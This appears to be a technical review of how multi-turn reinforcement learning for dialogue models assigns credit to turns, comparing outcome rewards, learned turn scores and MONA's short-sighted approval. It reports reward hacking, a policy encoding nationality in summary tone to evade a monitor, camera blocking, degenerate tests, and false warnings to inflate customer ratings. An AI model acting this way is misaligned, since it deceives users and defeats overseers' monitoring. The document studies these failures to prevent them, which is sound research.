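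In the earlier example, the judge's scores gave the four turns of rollout A returns of 2.5, 1.7, 1.6 and 0.9. According to the theorem, giving every turn the total of 2.5 instead leads to the same update on average. This still holds when the user sends messages between turns, as long as how the user responds does not change with the policy's parameters.

However, the two updates match only on average. Suppose a conversation has 15 turns, each turn's reward varies independently by the same amount, and no reply affects later rewards. Crediting a turn with the total then adds the noise of 14 irrelevant rewards to its own. The variance is about 15 times as large, so training needs about 15 times as many rollouts for equally precise updates. Recognising this problem, He and colleagues expect PPO, whose baseline changes as the response unfolds, to produce smoother updates than GRPO, and they propose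 a method that samples extra completions from selected points in a response.

The theorem also requires the outcome reward to equal the sum of the true rewards, and conversations can easily violate this. If the customer has forgotten the false statement by the end and rates the chat 0.9, the rating leaves out any harm the statement did, and more rollouts will not recover that information.

The training conversations should also come from the current policy, because the expectation is over the conversations that policy produces. DeepSeek's training met this condition only approximately. It generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed by the time it was trained on the later ones. Last year's support logs meet it far less closely, because they record another policy's replies and customers may since have learned, for example, that complaining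 twice gets them a voucher. Turn-level rewards from old logs have the same problem.

### Learning from a fixed set of conversations

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies learning from a fixed set of past trajectories (records of states and actions), each with only its total reward. The algorithm fits a reward function $\hat r$ for single steps so that the predicted rewards along each trajectory add up to roughly the recorded total. It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any standard method that needs them.

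Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total reward of a new policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the estimate from the fitted rewards. With $N$ trajectories of $H$ steps, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy that collected the data does. If $C$ stays the same, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee. That is a significant increase, but the requirement grows polynomially with length, and guarantees for data with step rewards usually depend on the same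 $C$.

Earlier analyses needed the old data to cover whole trajectories, which is much harder to achieve. Suppose the new policy picks a certain action twice as often as the old one at each of 15 steps, and the state records only the step number. Then $C$ is 2, but the sequence of those 15 actions is $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times as common under the new policy.

Whole-trajectory coverage is unnecessary, which is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel in the old data but not under a new policy. The proof shows why this rarely happens. Suppose many recorded conversations pass through the same state, such as "the customer knows a replacement is available", and then continue in various ways. If $\hat r$ overrated some openings by 0.2 and underrated others by 0.2, no single error in the endings could cancel both, so some predicted totals would be wrong. If the predicted totals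 fit well, then the errors before a shared state must be nearly the same for every opening, and the errors after it nearly the same for every ending. They therefore still cancel when the new policy combines openings and endings differently. States where this fails must be rare in the old data, and $C$ limits how much more often the new policy can visit them.

The proof relies on many trajectories passing through the same states. A language model's state is normally the entire history, so only one sequence of turns leads to each state, and conversations that diverge never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this case coverage of single actions essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories. In the example, $C$ would rise from 2 to 32,768. The usual guarantees for step rewards weaken in the same way, so this does not make step rewards better. The theory is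 just no longer informative about long conversations, unless a short summary can replace the history without losing anything that affects what happens next. The result also assumes that the rules for how states change are fixed, which is false if customers behave differently after the data is collected.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study policies that gather new data as they learn. Under a similar coverage condition, their bound for outcome rewards is worse than the bound for step rewards by only about a factor of $H$. But they also construct two-step problems in which the data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of reward parameters when the learner sees step rewards, and exponentially when it sees only totals. Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can also fail, because the policy may get stuck where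 it collects no informative data. A developer cannot easily tell whether outcome rewards will be nearly as good as step rewards for a given dialogue task or far worse.

Jia and colleagues also prove that if each action is rewarded by its advantage under any reference policy, the best policy under those rewards is also the best under the original outcome reward. An action's advantage is how much it raises the expected outcome if the reference policy takes over afterwards. Rewarding each action with the expected outcome itself, as some mathematics training does, can instead produce a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the reward scale. The total reward then counts the same eventual success at every step, so a conversation that looks promising for a long time can score higher than one that ends better.

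### Self-play with a reward at the end

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies end-of-conversation rewards to dialogue. In its method, OMAR, a single model plays every participant, each with its own character and goal. All participants speak at once in each turn, and their messages join a common history. Each participant receives one reward when the conversation ends. The team uses PPO rather than GRPO because GRPO compares independent samples, and participants in the same conversation influence one another's results.

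Treating the conversation as one long string of tokens made the advantages too noisy, so OMAR calculates them in two stages. It first passes the final reward back from turn to turn, using predicted returns to give each turn its own advantage. It then repeats the calculation over the tokens within each turn.

The team tested OMAR in SOTOPIA with Qwen2.5-7B, the same base model as *SOTOPIA-RL*. After some supervised training, the model played conversations of up to five turns per participant, and GPT-5 scored each participant on SOTOPIA's seven criteria. For evaluation, the trained model held 100 conversations with the base model, and the *SOTOPIA-RL* model talked to the same partner. GPT-5-Chat rated OMAR higher on every criterion the team reports. The gains were moderate on the criteria used in training and larger on five new ones, including empathy and willingness to compromise.

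This is encouraging for outcome rewards, but it doesn't show that they beat turn rewards, because OMAR also differed from *SOTOPIA-RL* in its training data, its use of self-play and the judge that supplied its reward. It had trained on all the SOTOPIA criteria in the evaluation, and its training judge was closely related to the model that scored the test.

A second experiment used an outcome that didn't need a judge. In the party game Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. Players on the winning side earned 1 and those on the losing side earned 0, with a 25% reduction for players eliminated early. Training raised the werewolf team's win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. This suggests that deception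 helped werewolves survive, but it doesn't show how much of the deception came from training.

Jiang and colleagues report severe reward hacking. One side wins every game of Werewolf even if everyone plays badly, so the final reward can reinforce nonsense. The models repeated the game's instructions, mixed languages and broke the required format. The team responded with supervised training on good conversations, early stopping and a GPT-5 check of every turn, and training easily collapsed without these measures. Any turn that failed GPT-5's check received a turn-level reward of zero, even if the player went on to win.

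So OMAR did not rely on the outcome alone, but GPT-5 had a much narrower role in each turn than the judges in *MICA* or *SOTOPIA-RL*. It only checked for unnatural, unreasoned or badly formatted messages. Passing the check earned no bonus, so the policy could not raise its reward by writing more impressive turns.

### The outcome usually needs a judge too

The main reply to this position is that, in dialogue, the outcome score usually comes from a judge or a simulated user as well. In OMAR's SOTOPIA experiment, GPT-5 supplied the final reward, and Gao and colleagues used satisfaction reported by a simulated customer. Rewarding only the outcome reduces the number of judgements, but the developer still depends on the judge.

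A judge that scores the conversation once, at the end, can take into account how the customer reacted, and this kind of hindsight was decisive in *SOTOPIA-RL*. But an error in that single score affects every turn. If a judge's errors were independent, averaging 30 turn scores would reduce the typical error to about 18% of that of a single score. Averaging would not reduce a consistent bias, such as a preference for long replies.

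DeepSeek's experience shows that policies can exploit a judge of whole responses. For reasoning tasks, the team declined to use learned reward models, whether outcome-based or process-based. For general requests, where no program could check the answer, it used a reward model that scored the helpfulness of the whole response. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a run in which this reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The team therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final model's last training stage. The paper's warning about reward hacking applies equally when a learned model scores the outcome of a dialogue.

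The case for outcome rewards is much stronger when a program can check the end state. If the lamp conversation should end with a replacement order, the program can check the shop's records for the correct item, address and Friday delivery, so persuasive wording cannot make a wrong order pass. τ-bench scores its retail tasks this way.

Such a check covers only what the records contain. It would miss the false statement in turn 2 if the booking was correct. Tan and colleagues' agent learned to cancel some orders without asking the customer to confirm. Training also needs someone to play the customer. If the simulated customer accepts a Monday delivery that a real one would refuse, the program can only compare the order with what the simulated customer agreed to.

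## The case for deriving turn credit from the outcome

A database check can confirm that the lamp conversation ended with the right order, but not which replies led to it. Another group of methods still takes the reward from the outcome, but estimates how much of it to credit to each turn. *SOTOPIA-RL* had GPT-4o judge each utterance's share of the final score. Other methods calculate the shares instead, either from many finished conversations or from a prediction of how the current one will end.

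### Learning the shares from finished conversations

Wang and colleagues built Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO) around a second language model, which starts as a copy of the policy. This model never writes a verdict. Its score for the reply at turn $k$ is a comparison of two probabilities:

$$s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y^k \mid h^k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^k \mid h^k)}.$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a small constant. The score is positive if the second model assigns the reply a higher probability than the reference does. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the turn score is a sum of token scores. With $\beta = 0.01$, a token that is twice as probable under the second model as under the reference adds about 0.007.

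Each round of training has four steps.

1. The policy holds a batch of conversations with a simulated user, and each conversation receives its outcome reward $R(\tau)$.
2. The trainer adds up the turn scores of each conversation and adjusts the second model so that $\sigma(s_1 + \dots + s_K)$ moves closer to $R(\tau)$.
3. The updated second model scores every turn.
4. The trainer turns these scores into rewards and updates the policy.

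Nobody labels individual turns. If conversations that open with a question about timing usually end well, the second model can fit those outcomes by making such questions more probable, which raises their score. Jia and colleagues' algorithm for old data similarly fitted step rewards to recorded totals.

Scores for single tokens were erratic. In one tutoring conversation, words such as "with" and "please" scored high at some points in training and low at others. The total score for the opening reply was much steadier, and from the 20th training step it ranked first among the turns.

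Plain ITPO uses $s_k$ directly as the reward for turn $k$. The scale of these scores drifts during training, even when the second model scores the same fixed conversations, so the team also built a normalised version, Norm-ITPO. It keeps only the relative sizes of the scores and takes the total from the actual outcome:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(s_j/\eta)}, \qquad r_k = w_k\, R(\tau).$$

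Suppose a conversation has three turns with scores 2, 1 and 0, and an outcome of 0.8. At a temperature $\eta$ of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The temperature decides how unequal the division is:

| Temperature | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 (used in the experiments) | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
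| 1 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Very large | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At a very low temperature, the highest-scoring turn gets all the credit. Yu and colleagues tried that extreme, with GPT-4o choosing the decisive utterance, and it did slightly worse than imitation alone. At a very high temperature, every turn gets an equal share regardless of its score. The scores in this example add up to 3, so the second model predicts an outcome of 0.95. Norm-ITPO instead divides the true outcome, 0.8, among the turns.

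### Calculated shares against a judge's shares

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks. A tutor had to solve a mathematics problem that the simulated student revealed only in part, a writing assistant had to produce a text close to a target article it couldn't see, and a doctor had to question a patient before giving a diagnosis and advice. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B simulated the user, and conversations lasted at most five or six turns. The scores below are out of 100, minus about 5 points for every thousand tokens the policy wrote. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

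| Update method | Division of the outcome | Tutoring | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained policy | 17.29 | 12.93 | 24.08 |
| RLOO | Whole outcome to every turn | 21.82 | 35.34 | 61.22 |
| RLOO | Judge's shares | 22.59 | 37.20 | 62.03 |
| RLOO | Random shares | 24.01 | 33.45 | 60.82 |
| RLOO | Token scores (PRIME) | 21.54 | 37.21 | 55.90 |
| RLOO | ITPO | 26.08 | 39.12 | 63.49 |
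| RLOO | Norm-ITPO | 29.33 | 39.59 | 66.14 |
| GRPO | Whole outcome to every turn | 21.41 | 37.28 | 61.67 |
| GRPO | Judge's shares | 22.57 | 37.15 | 60.56 |
| GRPO | Random shares | 20.71 | 36.00 | 58.64 |
| GRPO | Token scores (PRIME) | 24.53 | 33.99 | 53.12 |
| GRPO | ITPO | 23.51 | 39.92 | 63.07 |
| GRPO | Norm-ITPO | 26.83 | 37.86 | 68.66 |
| PPO | Outcome with a return-predicting model | 20.06 | 36.37 | 54.77 |
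| PPO | Token scores (PRIME) | 14.92 | 29.77 | 49.73 |
| PPO | ITPO | 21.51 | 37.44 | 54.87 |
| PPO | Norm-ITPO | 23.44 | 40.12 | 59.44 |

The judge has a narrower role here than in *MICA*. Qwen2.5-14B, the judge, reads the finished conversation together with the correct solution, target article or diagnosis, and assigns each turn a fraction. The fractions must add up to 1, and the trainer multiplies each by the outcome. The judge therefore can't raise a conversation's total, and a policy that learned to exploit the judge would gain nothing from a conversation that scored 0. In successful conversations, the policy still has an incentive to write replies that look decisive, because they receive a larger share of the credit.

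Dividing the outcome this way barely helped. Compared with giving every turn the whole outcome, using the judge's shares raised scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points under RLOO. Under GRPO, it raised the tutoring score by 1.2 points but lowered scores on the other two tasks by 0.1 and 1.1. Wang and colleagues call the judge's benefit stable, which fits only the RLOO results. Random shares raised the RLOO tutoring score by 2.2 points, more than the judge's shares did on any task. Random shares contain no information about which turn helped, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

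The evidence for Norm-ITPO is stronger. It beat the whole-outcome reward in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 points in one and by 3.4 to 7.5 in the other eight. But part of its advantage came from shorter output. In tutoring under RLOO, it gained 7.5 points. Less than half of that came from accuracy, which rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, and the rest came from cutting the policy's output from 1,440 tokens to 620. Plain ITPO left accuracy at 29.1%, so its 4.3-point gain came entirely from shorter output.

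Plain ITPO also needed the ordinary outcome advantage, added with equal weight, for training to converge, while Norm-ITPO did not. Norm-ITPO's largest lead over plain ITPO was 5.6 points, on the medical task under GRPO, though plain ITPO did better on writing under GRPO.

The judge may have done poorly because it was a weak model. Three human experts read 32 of the conversations and agreed on the best and worst turn in each, which gave 64 labels. Norm-ITPO's scores matched 48 of them and plain ITPO's matched 47, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model than the judge used in training, matched 58. A judge that good might well divide credit better than Norm-ITPO, but the team ruled out commercial models during training because of their cost and delay. The experts also chose turns by the quality of the reply, and a good reply may not have changed how the conversation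 ended, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence that a method assigns credit correctly.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested iStar, a close relative of ITPO, in SOTOPIA. iStar's second model learns from pairs of conversations, one with a better outcome than the other, and the trainer adds the resulting turn advantages to the usual outcome advantage. With GPT-4o as the partner, a Llama model of 8 billion parameters trained with iStar scored 7.16 for goal completion on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.68 for GRPO. When the model talked to itself, the scores were 8.06 and 7.92. These gains are 0.48 and 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, or about 7% and 2%, though the paper presents them as 48% and 14%. The larger gain clearly exceeds the variation between the three training runs, while the smaller one is close to it.

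### Simulating what would follow

Instead of analysing finished conversations, a trainer can take one reply and simulate what happens next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define the value of a reply as the expected reward of the whole conversation if it continues from there:

$$\text{MR}(y^k \mid h^k, g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\left[R(h^k, y^k, \text{continuation} \mid g)\right].$$

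The trainer estimates this by running three continuations of up to two further turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing a user who knows the goal $g$. The reward is the sum of task success, a length penalty, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. The trainer then compares candidate replies to the same history by these values. This is close to the matched comparison Zhang describes, except that the simulation usually stops before the conversation ends.

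In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying how to treat punctuation or common words. Reply A guesses and writes the code, while reply B asks the user what they want. A judge of helpfulness prefers A, which looks more complete. Checking the code gives both replies zero, since A's code is wrong and B contains none. When the simulation runs two turns ahead, B scores far higher because the user's answer leads to correct code.

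Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on document writing, programming and mathematics, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions. The version that kept generating new conversations as it learned from pairs of replies solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, against 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13.0% of the programming tasks, against 11.0%. Interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the writing task. That increase should be read with caution, because interactivity was part of the training reward and the evaluator was told to reserve the top rating for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". But on the writing task, the same mixture of rewards did worse without any simulated continuation than with one, two or three turns simulated ahead.

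In a study with human users, which is unusual in this field, 201 paid participants each wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, the prompted model or the trained one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% sooner. People took longest with the prompted model because it often asked unnecessary questions. Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the original. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

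These results show that people liked the trained model, but not that simulating ahead was the reason, because no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards or on outcomes alone. Training also made the model ask for clarification too often in some settings. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but the share of unambiguous questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

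Simulation also takes a lot of compute. Scoring one reply can take six further exchanges between the policy and the simulated user, so scoring just one candidate at each turn of a ten-turn conversation can take nearly 60 exchanges.

### Measuring progress towards an answer

If the correct answer is known, a trainer can measure how much each turn did to bring it within reach. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, do this for agents that search the web. A frozen copy of the original policy reads the conversation up to a given point and computes the probability of the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after $k$ tool calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

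$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

If a search halves the gap from 4 to 2, it gets a credit of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A redundant search that leaves the gap at 2 gets nothing, and opening a page that reduces it to 1 gets another 0.69. The credits add up to $\log(4/1) = 1.39$. As with *MICA*'s distances, the intermediate values cancel, so padding the search with useless calls can't increase the total. The logarithm matters because a reduction from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half the remaining uncertainty, while one from 5.1 to 5.0 removes almost none. In a test on Qwen3-4B, log ratios scored 35.5, plain differences in log-probability scored 32.4, and GRPO scored 30.0.

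A search often only finds a link, and the evidence appears when the agent opens it. *TRACE* therefore also credits each call for the progress made by the next two, then adds a small multiple of this credit to the outcome advantage. The average score over four search benchmarks rose from 29.5 with GRPO to 34.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5 to 38.1 for the 30-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark, the smaller model's score fell from 35.6 to 31.1 when the turn credit had too much weight, and from 35.6 to 28.9, below GRPO, when the credit extended too far ahead. These were single training runs, so small differences mean little.

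The same calculation could work in parts of a support chat. If the correct order is a replacement lamp for Friday, a question about timing would earn credit once the customer mentioned the deadline, because the order would then be easier to predict. The false statement would probably earn negative credit. But an apology may keep the customer in the chat without making the order easier to predict, and emotional support has no correct answer to predict. Tao and colleagues themselves doubt that the method suits long or open-ended outputs.

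*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) assigns turn credit without a known correct answer. The method samples several rollouts for one question and groups the final answers by meaning. It weights each group by size, adjusted for how well the retrieved documents support it. A turn's credit is the increase it produces in the probability of its rollout's final answer, multiplied by the weight of that answer's group.

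Suppose five of eight rollouts give one answer, two give another and one gives a third. Before the adjustment for evidence, the answers' weights are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. A search that doubles the probability of its rollout's answer gets a reward of 0.43 if that answer is the most common and 0.09 if it is the least common. On seven question-answering benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 36.0% of questions exactly, compared with 35.3% for the better of two other methods that use no correct answers. GRPO with the correct answers reached 37.1%. Giving every token the sum of the same turn rewards lowered the result to 35.1%, so crediting turns separately helped a little.

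If the majority is wrong, the method can reward the turns that led the policy to its mistake. Hu and colleagues introduced the adjustment for evidence to address this, and without it the score was 34.7%. The risk would be greater in customer service, because a policy that usually offers refunds would make refunds the majority outcome, whether or not customers wanted them.

### Luck, correlation and errors in the outcome

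Norm-ITPO assigns the whole outcome to the policy's replies and none of it to the user. If an easy-going customer accepts a poor offer, the replies still get the credit. Comparing rollouts with the same opening removes some differences between customers, but the same simulated customer may react differently from one rollout to the next.

Wu and colleagues object that learning from finished conversations is "correlational", because it finds replies that accompany success rather than cause it. The objection is too broad for ordinary outcome training. The policy samples each reply from its own distribution and can't see the user's hidden goal, so different replies to the same history amount to a randomised experiment, though a very noisy one. The objection applies more to a model such as ITPO's, which rarely sees the same history twice and has to generalise from similar ones. If cheerful replies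 are more common in conversations that are already going well, the model may learn to credit cheerfulness for their success.

A method that looks backwards is especially prone to this. *HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to guess a hidden action from everything before and after it. An action counts as important if this model gives it a higher probability than the policy did at the time. The paper applies the method to household and shopping tasks. In the lamp conversation, the customer's objection would make the false statement easy to guess, so the statement would get a high importance score even though it only did harm.

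Simulating ahead avoids much of this problem because the trainer changes the reply and sees what follows. It relies on the simulated user reacting as a real one would, but Phan and colleagues found that prompted models are easier customers than people are.

None of these methods can correct the outcome itself. Norm-ITPO's shares, like those in *SOTOPIA-RL*, can't be negative, so they can't deduct for harm that the customer's rating missed. The outcome scores in these experiments also have visible faults. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues score written documents by how much their wording overlaps with one article, so an equally good text in other words scores badly. On the medical task, a correct diagnosis with exactly the reference advice earns 8 to 10 points, but the same answer earns only 1 or 2 if it also includes general tips about diet and sleep. More accurate credit would only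 teach the policy to drop those tips sooner, including for patients who need them.

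## The case for approving each step without optimising across turns

A policy trained on an outcome score may learn to influence the score directly. For example, a support model rewarded according to the customer's final rating can learn to prepare the customer to give a good one, through a series of replies that each look harmless. The fourth position aims to remove the incentive for such strategies. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges each reply when the policy makes it, and later turns don't affect that reply's reward.

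Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, gave an early version of the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They called a system process-based if it breaks a task into reasoning steps that people can understand, and people supervise each step directly. In an outcome-based system, training optimises everything together for the final result. The James Webb Space Telescope shows how people can rely on process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having watched similar telescopes succeed or fail.

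Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to prefer process training. Some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, provide no outcomes to train on. Where outcomes do exist, a capable system will eventually game the measure if that is easier than doing the work. In their example of an AI business adviser, outcome training selects the decisions that look good in hindsight by the developer's chosen measure, while process training selects the decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance. They also expected strong pressure to train on outcomes, because a developer can almost always improve any one metric by training the whole system on it.

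The approach requires dividing a long task into short ones that make sense separately. A conversation is already divided into turns, but the value of a clarifying question depends on what follows it, so the overseer has to predict what will follow.

### Dense rewards and short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high return from an undesired strategy that requires combining at least two steps.

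In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best reply at turn $k$ maximises its own reward plus everything expected afterwards:

$$\pi(h^k) = \arg\max_{y}\left(r(h^k, y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=k+1}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-k}\, r_j\right]\right).$$

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with a forecast:

$$\pi(h^k) = \arg\max_{y}\left(r^{I}(h^k, y) + r^{A}(h^k, y)\right).$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the reply improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The trainer splits each rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the immediate reward and runs the usual policy gradient. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

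Scoring every turn does not achieve this by itself. Suppose the shop can deliver the customer's new lamp on Friday. At turn 2 the policy can tell the truth, or it can falsely warn that delivery usually takes two weeks, so that the Friday slot comes as a pleasant surprise. The judge can't see the delivery schedule, so it doesn't detect the lie. It gives the warning a lower score only because the warning sounds unhelpful.

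| Reply at turn 2 | Judge's score, turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Sum from turn 2 | Customer's final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| False warning | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.95 |

An outcome reward favours the false warning, and so does the sum of the judge's scores, even though the judge scored every turn. Only training on turn 2's own score favours the truth. A dense reward, which scores every turn, therefore doesn't make training short-sighted. Training is short-sighted only if no later reward flows back to an earlier turn, and developers can arrange that with or without a dense reward.

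*MICA* and the process-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* both use dense rewards but pass later scores back to earlier steps, so their training is not short-sighted. *SOTOPIA-RL* trains each reply on its own score alone. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if ordinary reinforcement learning passes step rewards back, the policy learns a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward, and this process can still include undetected hacks.

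Two theorems show how much it matters whether training maximises the sum of scores across turns or each turn's score separately. Jia and colleagues show that rewarding advantages under a reference policy leads to the best policy for the original outcome when training maximises their sum across turns. Farquhar and colleagues show that a policy that maximises each step's value under an expert's policy, one step at a time, does at least as well as the expert. Value and advantage differ only by an amount that the current reply cannot change, so both results can use essentially the same scores. Maximising their sum leads to the policy with the highest outcome reward, including any hack it contains, while maximising them one turn at a time guarantees only a result at least as good as the expert's.

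### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which a hack was available, and gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in each.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary policy was repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA policy received less training reward but consistently did better on separate, high-quality tests across ten training runs.

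In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, one of the method's designers, why MONA avoided trivial tests, since these can be perfectly correct. Lindner thought that the scoring model probably preferred thorough tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a reward for correctness alone. Lindner argued that a human overseer would have a similar preference, because the opening moves of a hack usually look odd for the task. For MONA to work, the overseer must score these moves a little lower than honest work, or at least no higher, but doesn't have to detect the hack.

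In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The team set up the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a policy that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points.

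MONA reached about that level, and ordinary training exceeded it while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The ordinary policy had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the debt of a Welsh teacher earning \$61,468 and spending \$61,113 as very low, but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the team swapped the nationalities, the ordinary policy's reward fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

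The team once reversed the monitor's reward by accident, so mentioning nationality earned points, but the ordinary policy still hid it. The monitor therefore can't fully explain the concealment. The team suspects that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never did, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9%. In a separate run, the original team applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and the agent stopped cheating.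 This shows that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the hack.

These results show that the mechanism works when a hack needs several steps and the overseer has no reason to favour the early ones. They are weaker evidence about conversation, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each and none of the three environments included a user whom the policy could influence.

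### Keeping outcomes out of the forecast

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan task, the team also scored each summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The policy soon learned to encode nationality in the tone again, because the tone affected the frozen model's decision. Training still passed no reward back from later steps, but the approval score itself now depended on the outcome.

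Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers judge whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, they judge how useful the step looks if the policy continues the task, without observing what it does next. Simulating the rest of the task with the policy itself loses most of the benefit, and using the real outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

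Several dialogue methods that look short-sighted are not safe in MONA's sense. Wu and colleagues compare single replies but score each one by simulating later turns, so a false warning scores higher if it makes the simulated customer happier two turns later. *SOTOPIA-RL* trains on one turn at a time, but its reward model learned from labels made with hindsight. The reward model can therefore reward manipulation that worked in those conversations, although it can't reward a new strategy for succeeding later.

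Outcomes can still influence training through a human overseer's forecasts. Filan raised an objection that Richard Ngo had made in 2020, using the example of an AI writing a book. An overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it, imagining a finished book that sells well and not realising that it will be propaganda. Training then rewards the first step of a plan that the overseer would have rejected if they had seen all of it.

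Filan concluded that the dangerous case is partial foresight, in which overseers foresee the high reward but not the bad method the policy will use to get it. Overseers who don't foresee the reward have no reason to approve the step, and those who foresee the method can refuse. Lindner accepted this reasoning but thought a person thinking a plan through was unlikely to foresee the result without the method. He agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might notice that a trick will succeed and bid up the forecast. A judge trained to predict customer ratings would pose a similar risk, because it could learn that false warnings tend to precede high ratings without learning why.

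Heath tested approval from a learned model in the grid environment. In the best version, the agent was not observed cheating, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The training runs were also short, at 768 to 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run.

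### The cost of limited foresight

A policy trained this way cannot learn from a plan's success if the overseer undervalues the plan's early steps. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts found the move baffling at first and brilliant later, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty learning it, if it could at all. Filan thought the example overstated the drawback, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. People can often recognise a good move that they would not have found, so a policy trained on their approval could still surpass them. Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed that level.

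In conversation, approving each step separately would discourage replies such as the three questions in a row that look like stalling but lead to the right lamp sooner. The evidence on how much harm this does is mixed. When *MICA* tested different weights, using only immediate rewards lowered average results only slightly, although results varied more between trials. Satisfaction fell when Gao and colleagues trained with turn scores alone, but that run also dropped the voucher penalty, so short-sighted training may not be the only cause.

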